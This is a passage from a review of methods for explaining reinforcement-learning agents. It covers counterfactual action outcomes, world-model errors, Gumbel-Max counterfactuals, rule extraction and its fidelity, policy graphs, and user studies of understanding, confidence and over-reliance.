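MiniGrid has seven actions, so a 24-step episode allows 144 single changes of action, and most of them are uninteresting. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, automate the choice with a method called COViz. Their agent drives a car on a busy motorway. At every step of 200 simulated drives, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its policy again. It compares where the car is seven steps later with where it would have been otherwise, and ranks the steps by

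$$Im(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $k$ is 7, $p$ marks the branch with the chosen action, $q$ marks the branch with the alternative, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of the return from a state.

The formula gives the left turn in Door Key a low score. Seven steps after step 5, the agent is 12 steps from the goal in one branch and 14 in the other. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount of 0.99, the two states are worth about 0.89 and 0.87, a difference of 0.02. If the turn had trapped the agent permanently, the difference would be 0.89, provided the agent's value estimate was accurate. If the agent wrongly valued the dead end at 0.87, the step would rank as low as a harmless detour. The ranking is therefore unreliable for finding faults that the agent's own value estimates don't reflect.

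Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing steps where the second-best action had a much lower $Q$ than the best. This worked badly because the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two branches looked almost identical. They acknowledge that changing a single action often has little effect or is easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

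An earlier method already keeps up the alternative for several steps. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a user's question, such as why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall. They turn the suggested route into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's values:

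$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ comes from the trained agent, and $Q_I$ rewards the actions the user asked about. The rewards in $Q_I$ are weighted by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the starting state and $\sigma$ sets how far from that state the user's suggestion has an effect. In a simplified case, going up is worth 0.8 and going right is worth 0.6. A bonus of 0.3 for going right makes the agent go right at first. At a distance of $\sigma$, the bonus has shrunk to about 0.11, so the agent goes up again.

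The program then simulates both policies with a model of the environment, translates the results into concepts such as "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that only one policy has. A user could then ask a better question about Door Key, such as why the agent fetches the key before going to the door. The alternative branch would send the player to the locked door without the key and keep it there long enough for the user to see the consequence.

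Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for a small grid with traps and a monster. People tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information. But the survey asked which explanation helped them most and didn't test their understanding. The team also notes that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

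### When the model is wrong about the world

COViz restarts the actual simulator from a saved state, so its branches show what would happen in the environment, whereas a CODEX branch would show only what the agent's world model predicts. Mathes and colleagues regard using the world model as an advantage because it can reveal gaps in what the agent has learned about its world. For example, if a branch showed the door opening for a player without a key, an engineer would learn that the model had not learned the rule about keys. But the tag would read only "The door is open", and a user who trusted it could conclude that the key is unnecessary.

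In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) set up a medical version of this mistake. In their simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a patient has four vital signs and can receive three treatments. A well-informed policy treated 1,000 simulated patients. The researchers then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, learned a model from the remaining data, and used it to train a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the old one under two standard evaluation methods, although it was actually worse.

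About 10 per cent of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment and every simulated branch ended with the patient going home early, although the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not receive glucose readings, and it had learned that patients usually go home when the other three signs are normal and treatment stops. A doctor could find this error by comparing the branches with the patient's chart, but someone who took the branches as fact would conclude that the new policy would have saved about 100 lives.

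Errors are especially likely when an alternative leads away from the agent's usual path. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that world models tend to lose information about aspects of the environment that don't directly matter to the policy. This is a problem for counterfactual demonstrations because the most unusual alternatives can reveal the most about an agent, but they also lead to the states its world model predicts least reliably.

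The model's predictions are fairly easy to check where a simulator exists. MiniGrid can run the same alternative action from the same state, so a program could show the actual outcome beside the predicted one and mark any differences. The user would then learn both what would have happened and what the model gets wrong, but this check isn't possible for a real patient.

Predictions also become less reliable as a branch gets longer, because each one starts from the one before. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, list compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. Suppose a model predicts 98 per cent of steps correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that a branch of $n$ steps contains no error is then $0.98^n$:

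| Steps in the branch | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 15 | 74% |
| 24 | 62% |

A comparison needs two branches, and the chance that two 15-step branches are both free of errors is about 55 per cent. Shorter branches are less likely to contain errors, but they can end too soon. In episode 8, the player needs nine steps to get from the key to the open door, so a seven-step branch would end before the event that makes the key important.

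The 98 per cent is an illustration, since Mathes and colleagues don't report how accurate their world models are. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If they mostly occur in a few unfamiliar situations, more than 74 per cent of 15-step branches will be correct, but branches that enter those situations will be correct much less often. One error can also lead to others. For example, if the model puts the triangle on the wrong square, every later move starts from that square.

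### Predicting again or keeping the same luck

In an environment with chance events, even a perfect world model may not show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a drone can fly over a ridge, through an open valley or through a sheltered valley. A gust strikes one flight in five, whatever route the drone takes. The gust causes a crash on the ridge or in the open valley but does no harm in the sheltered valley. On one flight, the drone flew over the ridge, was struck by a gust and crashed.

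| Route | Chance of arriving, predicted afresh | Chance of arriving, given that the gust struck |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge (chosen) | 80% | 0% |
| Open valley | 80% | 0% |
| Sheltered valley | 100% | 100% |

The gust that brought the drone down on the ridge would also have brought it down in the open valley. A fresh prediction gives the open valley an 80 per cent chance of success, so comparing that prediction with a record of the crash wrongly makes the ridge look like a mistake. Fresh predictions give the sheltered valley an advantage of 20 percentage points, which is the relevant figure for planning tomorrow's flight. Someone investigating this crash would instead want to know that the drone would certainly have survived in the sheltered valley.

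Oberst and Sontag call the first kind of answer *interventional* and the second *counterfactual*. To calculate the second, researchers use a structural causal model, which puts all chance events into a separate variable $u_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

They infer from the record the value of $u_t$, or the probability of each possible value, then change the action and apply $f$ with the same $u_t$. In the example, $u_t$ represents whether the gust struck.

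A standard run of DreamerV2's world model draws new random codes for every branch, so by this definition CODEX's counterfactuals would be fresh predictions. The difference is small in Door Key, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. It could still matter if the agent hadn't yet seen the key, because the model might put the key on a different square in each branch. In StarCraft II, a new shard could appear somewhere else in the alternative branch and change the marines' route. A user might easily attribute the new route to the action instead.

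Keeping the same luck is harder than it sounds, because data can't determine how chance would have turned out under another action. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Second action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The agent took the first action and reached state 2. To find where the second action would have led, we can model the environment as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and moving to the state whose interval contains it. Each state's interval is as long as its probability under the chosen action. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, which would have led to state 3 under the second action. But if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number would have led to state 4. Both orders produce exactly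 the same frequencies, so no experiment could distinguish them.

State 3 seems a strange answer, because the second action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a rule: the outcome can switch to another state only if that state's probability has risen by a larger factor than the observed state's. Their *Gumbel-Max* model follows this rule. It gives each state $j$ a random number $g_j$, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and picks the state with the highest

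$$\log p_j + g_j$$

For the counterfactual, the program keeps values of $g_j$ that fit the observed outcome and changes only the probabilities $p_j$. In the example, this gives a 77 per cent chance of staying in state 2 and a 23 per cent chance of reaching state 4. The rule is sensible, but Oberst and Sontag admit that it is an assumption that data cannot test.

Researchers could try the same approach with DreamerV2, since its codes consist of discrete variables. They would keep the random numbers used to sample each variable and change only the action. However, those numbers probably would not correspond to identifiable events such as a gust.

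In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead design world models for this purpose. Their *counterfactual world model* receives the observed step and the alternative action, and edits the observed outcome rather than predicting the new one from scratch. If a simulator can replay the same chance events with different actions, they train the model on the resulting pairs of outcomes. Otherwise, they start with a diffusion world model, which turns random noise into the next image. They work backwards to find the noise that would produce the observed image, then generate a new image from the same noise with the other action.

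They tested the second approach on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid randomly generated cacti and birds. The counterfactual model changed the pixels around the obstacles by an average of 2.34, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model. It was therefore much better at keeping the same cactus in place when the dinosaur jumped instead of standing. Agents trained with it hit 3.77 per cent of obstacles, compared with 7.89 per cent for agents trained with the ordinary model, though the second figure varied greatly between training runs.

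Kim and colleagues also prove that such models can be easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of an action. Their aim is to train agents, and any causal model that matches the environment's probabilities avoids bias for that purpose. An explanation needs more, because a user who asks where the second action would have led wants one answer, and models that are equally valid for training could give different ones, such as "state 3", "state 4" or "probably still state 2".

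### Two outcomes on one screen

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people learn anything from seeing both outcomes. COViz shows the agent's car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it as their paths diverge. The team trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. After watching four scenes for each agent, participants judged which of two rewards that agent prioritised.

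Some participants also saw *reward bars*, which split the agent's expected return into a part for each kind of reward. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation:

| Explanation | People | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 27 | 0.31 |
| COViz | 30 | 0.42 |
| Reward bars | 31 | 0.45 |
| COViz and reward bars | 27 | 0.64 |

The combination did significantly better than each of the other three, while COViz and the bars didn't differ significantly. In the second study, 49 people used all three types of explanation and scored 0.40 with COViz, 0.48 with the bars and 0.63 with both. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised that score, but practice can't explain the combination's advantage in the first study.

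The team describes both COViz and the bars as better than random, which is puzzling because guessing between two rewards should give 0.5, and three of the four scores in the first study are lower than that. Perhaps the questionnaire allowed a third answer or the scoring was stricter than described. The comparison between the groups is still informative, but it is hard to tell how well anyone understood the agents.

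The combination probably succeeded because a video shows an action's consequences but not which of them the agent values. When a car moves into the right-hand lane, it both changes lanes and reaches that lane, so the video looks the same whichever of the two the agent values. CODEX's tags would have the same limitation. DreamerV2's world model also predicts the reward at each step, so a program could print that prediction beside the tags, although this would add little in Door Key, where only the goal brings a reward.

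Participants in the second study gave the most correct answers with the combination, but in their preference rankings, 26 of the 49 put it last and 28 put COViz first.

### Changing the image until the action changes

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the agent and its policy the same and shows what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) does this for Atari games. In its Pacman example, the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill. When the program removes a ghost from the image, the agent takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost and hadn't overlooked the route.

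The method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose. One network, the generator, learns to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, for instance from "left" to "right". A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated frames from real ones and to recognise which action a frame belongs to. The generator tries to reduce

$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls} L_{cls} + \lambda_{rec} L_{rec}$$

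The first term is high when a frame looks unrealistic, and the second is high when the discriminator doesn't classify the frame as matching the requested action. The third is high when converting the frame back doesn't restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights.

The new frames made the agent choose the requested action in 46 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the previous method. Training uses the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action instead of the agent's actual output, which may be why so many frames still fail. Each new frame also replaces all four of the recent frames the agent normally receives, which removes any information about movement.

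The user study compared three groups: 30 people saw only original frames, 28 also saw images from the earlier method and 23 also saw images from the new one. They had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents. The groups averaged 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3 points. The images helped with this task, but not with choosing the right agent for scoring points or surviving longer, and they didn't make people more satisfied. Each image also came with a label giving the action it was supposed to produce. Success rates for the three agents were between 46 and 59 per cent, so if the images in the study failed at the same rate, around half of those labels were wrong.

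The agent in Door Key may use the key's position to find its way, or it may have memorised a route. Moving the key would show which more directly than changing an action would. Researchers could do this in the game, without a generator, but the key would have to be in its new position from the start of the episode, because a DreamerV2 agent also remembers earlier images.

### Showing the state the agent needed

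Singh and colleagues also show people a different state, but they generate it with a world model. Suppose a user wanted the agent to open a cupboard, but the agent walked past it. An ordinary world model can predict the state after opening the cupboard. They add a *reverse world model*, which takes that later state and the desired action and predicts what the world should have looked like beforehand. They train it alongside DreamerV3's ordinary model, using the same recorded sequences but playing them backwards for the reverse model.

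The researchers tested the method with a simulated robot that makes coffee by fictional recipes, which could include lava or milk straight from a cow. They deliberately overfitted each agent to one unchanging kitchen so that it would struggle when something changed. In each of four scenarios, they removed, moved or blocked an object, and the robot failed or worked inefficiently. Seventy people watched a video of each attempt and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the treatment group, but not the 33 in the control group, also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated image of what the agent expected.

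Participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers did | Correct, treatment | Correct, control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
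| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

The difference in accuracy is large, and it is statistically significant in every scenario. The overall test appears to treat each person's four answers as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but the tests for individual scenarios don't have this problem. The hardest scenario was the missing non-essential object, where 10 of the 37 people with the images found the cause, compared with 1 of the 33 without them.

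People answered seven questions rating their satisfaction with the error reports they had seen. The treatment group's ratings were significantly higher (p ≈ 0.0036, so a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the images had no effect).

Trust was also higher in the treatment group, but the evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.034). This may not be an improvement, because the robot had performed badly in every scenario. Greater trust would be reasonable in the error reports but not in the robot.

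The strongest of the three survey results was for mental workload, which the treatment group rated as significantly lower (p ≈ 0.0000976). However, they were not significantly faster, averaging 3.55 minutes per scenario compared with 3.68 minutes for the control group.

The images helped people in the study find what had changed, but it is less clear how much they revealed about the agent. Each agent knew only one kitchen, so an image of what it expected would look much like the original kitchen. People could have found the change by comparing that image with the altered kitchen. Giving a third group ordinary screenshots of the original kitchen would show whether the reverse world model adds anything.

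The training also doesn't require the agent to choose the desired action in the generated state. The reverse model learns which states came before an action in the recorded data, and those states usually include objects irrelevant to the choice. Unlike Huber and colleagues, Singh and colleagues don't report how often their images would change the agent's action. They could measure this by rebuilding the kitchen to match each image and letting the robot try again.

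## Testing whether a summary is faithful and useful

CODEX's summaries need to be tested against the agent's behaviour, but a summary could pass that test and still omit the most important event or confuse readers. Mathes and colleagues measured only how compact their clusters were, using silhouette scores and cosine similarity. They judged by eye whether the summaries kept the important information, and did not test whether the summaries matched the agent's policy or how they affected readers.

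| Question | A test for CODEX | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Are the clusters compact? | Score the clusters, then do the same for an untrained agent | The scores are low, or the untrained agent's are just as high |
| Does the summary keep what mattered? | Plant a known event in many episodes and count the summaries that include it | The player drops the key at the locked door and no line mentions it |
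| Does the summary match the policy? | Use it to predict the agent's actions in new states | Always naming the agent's most common action works equally well |
| Do people judge the agent better? | Ask people with and without the summary what the agent will do next | Readers feel better informed but predict no better |

### Keeping the events that matter

Researchers should decide which events matter before they see the summary, because almost any line can seem important afterwards. For Door Key, the obvious events are taking the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. Researchers can calculate *recall*, the share of listed events that the summary includes, and *precision*, the share of its lines that report a listed event. The summary of episode 8 includes all three events, and three of its 11 lines report them, so its recall is 100 per cent and its precision is 27 per cent.

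If the episode has 19 copies of the tag about the key, ten about the open door and one about the goal, a program that drew 11 of the 145 tags at random would include all three events only about 3 per cent of the time. CODEX clearly beats chance here, but the plain list of events suggested earlier as a comparison would score 100 per cent on both measures.

Researchers could find out what CODEX tends to miss by planting events in episodes. For example, they could make the player drop the key in front of the door and pick it up again after one, three or ten steps, with 100 episodes for each delay. If nearly all the summaries of the ten-step episodes mentioned the drop and hardly any of the one-step summaries did, users would know how long a mistake has to last before CODEX reports it.

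### Predicting success from clustered steps

Another way to test whether clusters keep what mattered is to use them to predict how each run ended. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this in *Divergent Paths* for agents built on large language models, which work through a task by writing actions and reading the responses. A text encoder turned each action and each response into 3,072 numbers. For each task, the team then used HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of five, to group the steps from up to 50 runs, so each run became a sequence of cluster numbers, such as 4, 4, 9, 2. CODEX drops noise points, but Gill and colleagues kept them as an extra group.

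The team trained a simple classifier on about 33 runs of a task to recognise which sequences led to success, then tested it on the remaining runs. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges below cover three language models, and the last column is for a classifier given the average of all the vectors in a run, without clustering.

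| Benchmark | Clusters, order ignored | Clusters, with adjacent pairs | No clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.86–0.92 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.89–0.93 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 0.86–0.91 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.83–0.93 |
| AgentClinic (medical diagnosis) | 0.69–0.79 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.85 |

Replacing thousands of numbers per step with a single cluster number lost little information about the outcome on the first two benchmarks, but lost more in AgentClinic. Adding the order of the steps usually made little difference, so the kinds of step a run contained were mostly enough to predict its outcome.

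This is encouraging for clustering in general, but it doesn't show that people could tell the outcome from a few exemplars. The classifier used every step and didn't require the clusters to be interpreted. The team also excluded tasks where all ten trial runs succeeded or all ten failed, so the scores apply only to tasks with mixed outcomes.

Some steps show the result without showing what led to it. Gill and colleagues removed the final step of each AgentClinic run before clustering because it contains the diagnosis. A similar test of CODEX would have to remove "The player reached the goal". It would also have to cluster tags from many episodes together, because CODEX's clusters in one episode don't correspond to those in another.

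Predicting the outcome before a run ends is a harder test. A separate model, trained for this task, uses the original vectors instead of the clusters. When set to stop a run only if it was at least 90 per cent confident of the outcome, it stopped 45 per cent of runs on τ²-Bench and predicted 84 per cent of those correctly. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37 per cent and predicted 90 per cent of those correctly. On AgentClinic, its predictions were close to chance.

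### Turning an explanation into rules

Predicting whether an agent succeeds is different from predicting what it does. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test the second directly in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They convert a written explanation into rules, compare the actions the rules produce with the agent's, and then use the rules to control the task.

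Their method starts from about 10,000 recorded steps of a trained agent and a user's question, such as when the agent will tilt an antenna upwards. A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves the relevant steps. The rest of the procedure doesn't use a language model:

1. Divide each feature of the state into levels, such as low and high. One way is to train a small decision tree to predict the action from that feature alone and use the tree's splitting points as the boundaries.
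2. Group the resulting states with k-means.
3. In each cluster, keep the most frequent states until they cover a set share of the steps, such as 70 per cent.
4. Write down the levels that all the remaining states share. For example, if signal quality is always low but interference varies, the condition mentions only signal quality.
5. Join the levels within a cluster with "and", and the conditions from different clusters with "or".

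The explanation for an action is therefore a list of conditions in which the agent often takes it. To turn it into rules, the program gives each condition $c$ and action $a$ a weight:

$$w_{c,a} = \frac{N_{ca}}{N_c}$$

$N_c$ is the number of recorded steps that meet the condition, and $N_{ca}$ is the number of those steps at which the agent takes the action. If a condition holds at 100 steps and the agent tilts the antenna upwards at 80 of them, the weight is 0.8. In a new state, the program adds up each action's weights across the matching conditions and chooses the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one.

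*Fidelity* is how closely the rules' choices match the agent's. Accuracy, the share of steps where they agree, can hide poor results for rare actions. The team therefore also reports the F1 score, which falls if the rules often miss an action or choose it wrongly.

Terra and colleagues compared their method with Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), an earlier method that looks for a short logical expression covering every state in which the agent took an action. They used three standard control tasks and a simulated mobile network whose agents adjust antennas at seven base stations. With only two levels per feature, and averaged over several settings, the results were:

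| Environment | APE accuracy | APE F1 | New method's accuracy | New method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | – | – | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 42.8% | 35.1% | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | – | – | 75.1% | 54.0% |
| Antenna tilt | 72.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 52.4% |

APE produced no explanation for CartPole or MountainCar because at least one action occurred with every combination of levels. For example, if an agent has pushed left at least once in every kind of state, an expression covering all those states contains no condition. The new method avoids this by ignoring rare cases, but where both methods worked, APE had the higher F1 score.

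Results improved with better boundaries between levels and with more levels. In LunarLander, boundaries from decision trees gave an average accuracy of 49.0 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for median boundaries. In MountainCar, increasing the number of levels from two to five raised F1 from 60.9 to 86.9 per cent. Adjusting the boundaries to maximise F1 raised it to 88.9 per cent, with an accuracy of 93.7 per cent.

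This improvement made the explanation harder to read. It had 18.7 conditions on average, up from 7.9 with two levels, and 3.5 of them appeared under more than one action. A different adjustment, designed to remove these duplicates, reduced them to 0.9 and the total to 15.6, with an F1 of 87.7 per cent. That seems better for a human reader, who would gain little from another 1.2 percentage points of F1.

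### When faithful rules perform badly

Terra and colleagues also ran the rules in each environment. For the three control tasks, they report rewards scaled so that the largest absolute value recorded in each environment equals 100. The rules from the comparison with APE scored 17.4 in CartPole, −35.2 in LunarLander and −83.3 in MountainCar, where −100 means failure. APE's rules scored −69.2 in LunarLander. The scores aren't comparable between environments, and they don't measure what share of the original agent's reward the rules achieved.

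CartPole shows why high agreement may not be enough. The rules matched almost three quarters of the agent's actions but balanced the pole poorly. The team attributes the failures in CartPole and LunarLander to wrong actions in a few critical states. One bad push can tip the pole too far to recover, even after many correct ones.

MountainCar went better. The best rules scored about −63, so they reached the top of the hill in at least some episodes. The antenna task provides the only direct comparison with the agent's own reward:

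| Controller | Accuracy | F1 | Reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | – | 11.08 |
| APE's rules | 72.0% | 60.2% | 10.54 |
| New rules, two levels | 70.4% | 59.3% | 10.88 |
| New rules, six levels, adjusted for F1 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 10.10 |

The two-level rules earned 98 per cent of the agent's reward, while the six-level rules earned only 91 per cent despite matching the agent's actions much more often. Reward is therefore a poor substitute for fidelity. Rules can earn a high reward while choosing different actions from the agent, and an engineer who used the two-level rules to explain the agent would be wrong about nearly three actions in ten. It would also help to compare these figures with the reward for leaving every antenna where it is, which might not be far below them.

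The fidelity scores may also be too high, because the team tested the rules on the same recorded steps that produced them. They should have set some episodes aside for testing. Even those episodes would only contain states from the agent's own play. If the rules were choosing the actions, one mistake may lead to states that the agent never visits, and the rules were built without data from those states.

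Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, address this by adding small random changes to the recorded states and computing the original policy's action in each. They also use DAgger, a training procedure that collects the original policy's actions in states the imitation reaches. Their method is for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. It divides the states with a decision tree whose branches can combine several features, such as position and speed, and fits a linear formula for the action in each region. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report fidelity, task performance and the number of parameters separately, and claim better results than existing methods on nine control tasks. They also used the rules to improve the original agents, which is good evidence that the rules are useful, at least to engineers.

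These tests don't work on CODEX's summaries in their present form. "The door is open" is true at many steps, but it doesn't link a situation to an action, so a program can't turn it into a rule. A weaker test would compare an agent that seeks the key with one that has memorised a route. Researchers could move the key, run both agents, and see whether a reader or a classifier can match each summary to the right agent. If the summaries can't be matched, they have left out the most important difference between the two policies.

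### Describing behaviour and finding its cause

Even rules that matched every action would not explain how the agent came to follow them. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to clustering in *Unveiling the Black Box*. They train agents to attack simulated computer networks and explain the agents using signals recorded during training, such as how uncertain an agent is about its next action. They compare this approach with SHAP, with another method for explaining single decisions, and with what they call "CODEX-style" clustering.

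Their version of CODEX is quite different from the original, so this comparison doesn't test CODEX itself. Their version adds up the positive and negative attribution scores for each training episode, which measure how much each input feature counted for or against an action, and clusters the episodes by these two totals. The three resulting groups contain mostly failed episodes, exploratory ones, and ones where the agent confidently pursues its goal. The original CODEX clusters tags and latent states within an episode of an agent that has finished training.

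Goel and colleagues themselves rated the diagnostic value of the clusters as moderate and that of their own framework as high, and they acknowledge that the methods aren't directly comparable. Nobody was asked to use either method to find a fault, and they have not yet tested their framework with practitioners.

They object that the clusters are "fundamentally descriptive", meaning that the clusters identify kinds of behaviour but don't explain why the agent moves from one to another. This is also true of the original CODEX, since a boundary between latent clusters doesn't reveal what the agent has learned.

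Still, a description can help identify what needs explaining, as one of the team's own examples shows. An agent in a large network became almost certain of its choices between training episodes 19 and 25, while its reward was still rising. The reward later collapsed and never recovered. A chart of the agent's favourite action in each episode shows it settling on one action from about episode 18 and then on another (connecting to a Git service) from episode 28 to the end. The chart doesn't explain these preferences, but it would have alerted an engineer at about the same time as the signals of uncertainty.

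Those signals don't prove a cause either. The loss of uncertainty came before the fall in reward, but both could have resulted from something else in training. To test this, the team could force the agent to keep exploring and see whether its reward still collapsed.

They did run such a comparison for *prioritised replay*, a technique that makes an agent learn more often from steps whose results differed most from its predictions. Agents in two large networks earned less reward with the technique than without it, which is much better evidence of a cause. The training signals suggested that this happened because the agents kept returning to surprising steps that were no longer useful.

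A description can prompt an investigation of odd behaviour only if it includes that behaviour. If CODEX doesn't mention that the player dropped the key, nobody will ask why.

### Reading a policy as a graph

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, tested whether ordinary people can read an explanation of a whole policy. Their method, CAPS, draws the policy as a graph in which each node represents a group of similar states and each arrow shows an action and how likely it is to lead to another node. In Mountain Car, one node is labelled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". Its arrow shows that the agent never accelerates there, and the node also lists an expected 47 steps to the finish and no risk of failure.

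CAPS builds the graph from at most 500 recorded steps. It clusters them with a decision tree that separates real states from artificial ones spread evenly over the same space. A deeper tree gives more nodes, each with a more consistent action, so CAPS chooses a depth to balance accuracy against the size of the graph. Users supply phrases for the labels, and CAPS labels each node with the phrases that are true of enough of its states.

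The first user study had 163 online workers. Each saw one of three still images from Mountain Car, and most also saw one of three graphs. They had to find the node that matched the image. The team then revealed the correct node and asked them to choose the agent's next action.

| Explanation | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
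| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, 80 per cent of people interpreted the policy correctly with CAPS and 10 per cent did with the next best method, but the results in the paper support figures of 70 and 16 per cent. The difference is still large and statistically significant.

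People may have done better with CAPS simply because it described each node in words, while the other two graphs had no written labels. Adding the same kind of labels to those graphs would show whether CAPS also groups the states better.

The people without a graph did much worse than random guessing among the car's three actions. They probably expected the car to accelerate towards the flag, but it first has to roll back to gain momentum. Mountain Car suits the study because common sense leads to the wrong answer. But people could read the agent's action from the arrow beside the correct node, so the study mainly tested whether they could use the graph. Asking about a steeper hill, or removing the graph before the questions, would better test what they had learned about the agent.

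### Why confidence is not understanding

The second study tested counterfactual questions on students. They rated how well they understood the agent, studied a CAPS graph and answered three questions about it. They could then ask up to three "what if" questions before rating their confidence again. The results cover 51 people for Gridworld (a simple grid task) and 44 for Mountain Car.

According to the abstract, 68.2 per cent of users gained confidence, but the detailed results show a gain for 29.4 per cent in Gridworld and 47.7 per cent in Mountain Car. Of 44 people, 68.2 per cent would be 30, nine more than the 21 who gained confidence in Mountain Car. The abstract's figure may also include people who started with the highest rating and kept it.

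Even the larger figure would reveal little about understanding, because people often don't know how much they have understood. One of the questions asked how many steps the agent would need to finish:

| Confidence at the start | Gridworld: people | Gridworld: correct | Mountain Car: people | Mountain Car: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 2 | 50% | 6 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 100% | 8 | 88% |
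| 2 | 9 | 44% | 14 | 71% |
| 3 (highest) | 31 | 55% | 16 | 75% |

The most confident people did worse than many who doubted themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the most confident people thought they already knew how the environment worked and didn't consult the graph.

A loss of confidence can also be an improvement. Ten people became less confident in Gridworld, and only four of them had answered this question correctly. Their lower ratings were probably more realistic, but a study that measures success by gains in confidence would count them as failures.

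People who gained confidence were right more often than others, which the team takes as a sign that CAPS improves understanding. But everyone answered the three questions before asking any "what if" questions, so their accuracy can't show whether the counterfactuals helped. The study also had no comparison group without counterfactuals, so people might have felt more confident after spending the same time with the graph alone.

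Objective measures avoid much of this problem. In their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues counted how often people identified the cause of a robot's failure with and without the generated images. By contrast, the high ratings for Zhang and colleagues' clusters show that people agreed with the descriptions, but not that they could predict what the agent would do.

### Trusting the agent too much

Accurate and readable explanations can still make people rely on an agent when they shouldn't. Terra and colleagues note that people seem to prefer textual explanations to graphical ones, whatever their expertise, but that text can cause over-reliance. For the claim about over-reliance, they cite a 2025 study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju of people making decisions with a conversational assistant that explains an AI system.

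To detect over-reliance, researchers have to include cases where the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent gives good advice in 80 of 100 cases, and people can accept or reject it:

| | Without a summary | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
| Bad advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 80 |

In this made-up example, the summary raises acceptance from 78 to 96 cases, so a survey would probably find more trust. But people make slightly worse decisions because they now accept nearly all the bad advice. If accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, the summary is considerably worse than the total suggests.

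A study of CODEX could measure both understanding and over-reliance. Some participants would watch recorded episodes without text, while others would also read either CODEX's summary or the plain list of changes to the key and the door. All participants would then see rooms where the key had moved, predict whether the agent would reach the goal, and say how sure they were. Half the agents would seek the key and half would follow a memorised route. Participants who confidently expected the memorising agents to succeed would be relying on them too much.

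Such a study would need more people than most studies in this field have. If people were right half the time without a summary and 70 per cent of the time with one, a study that asked each person one question would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

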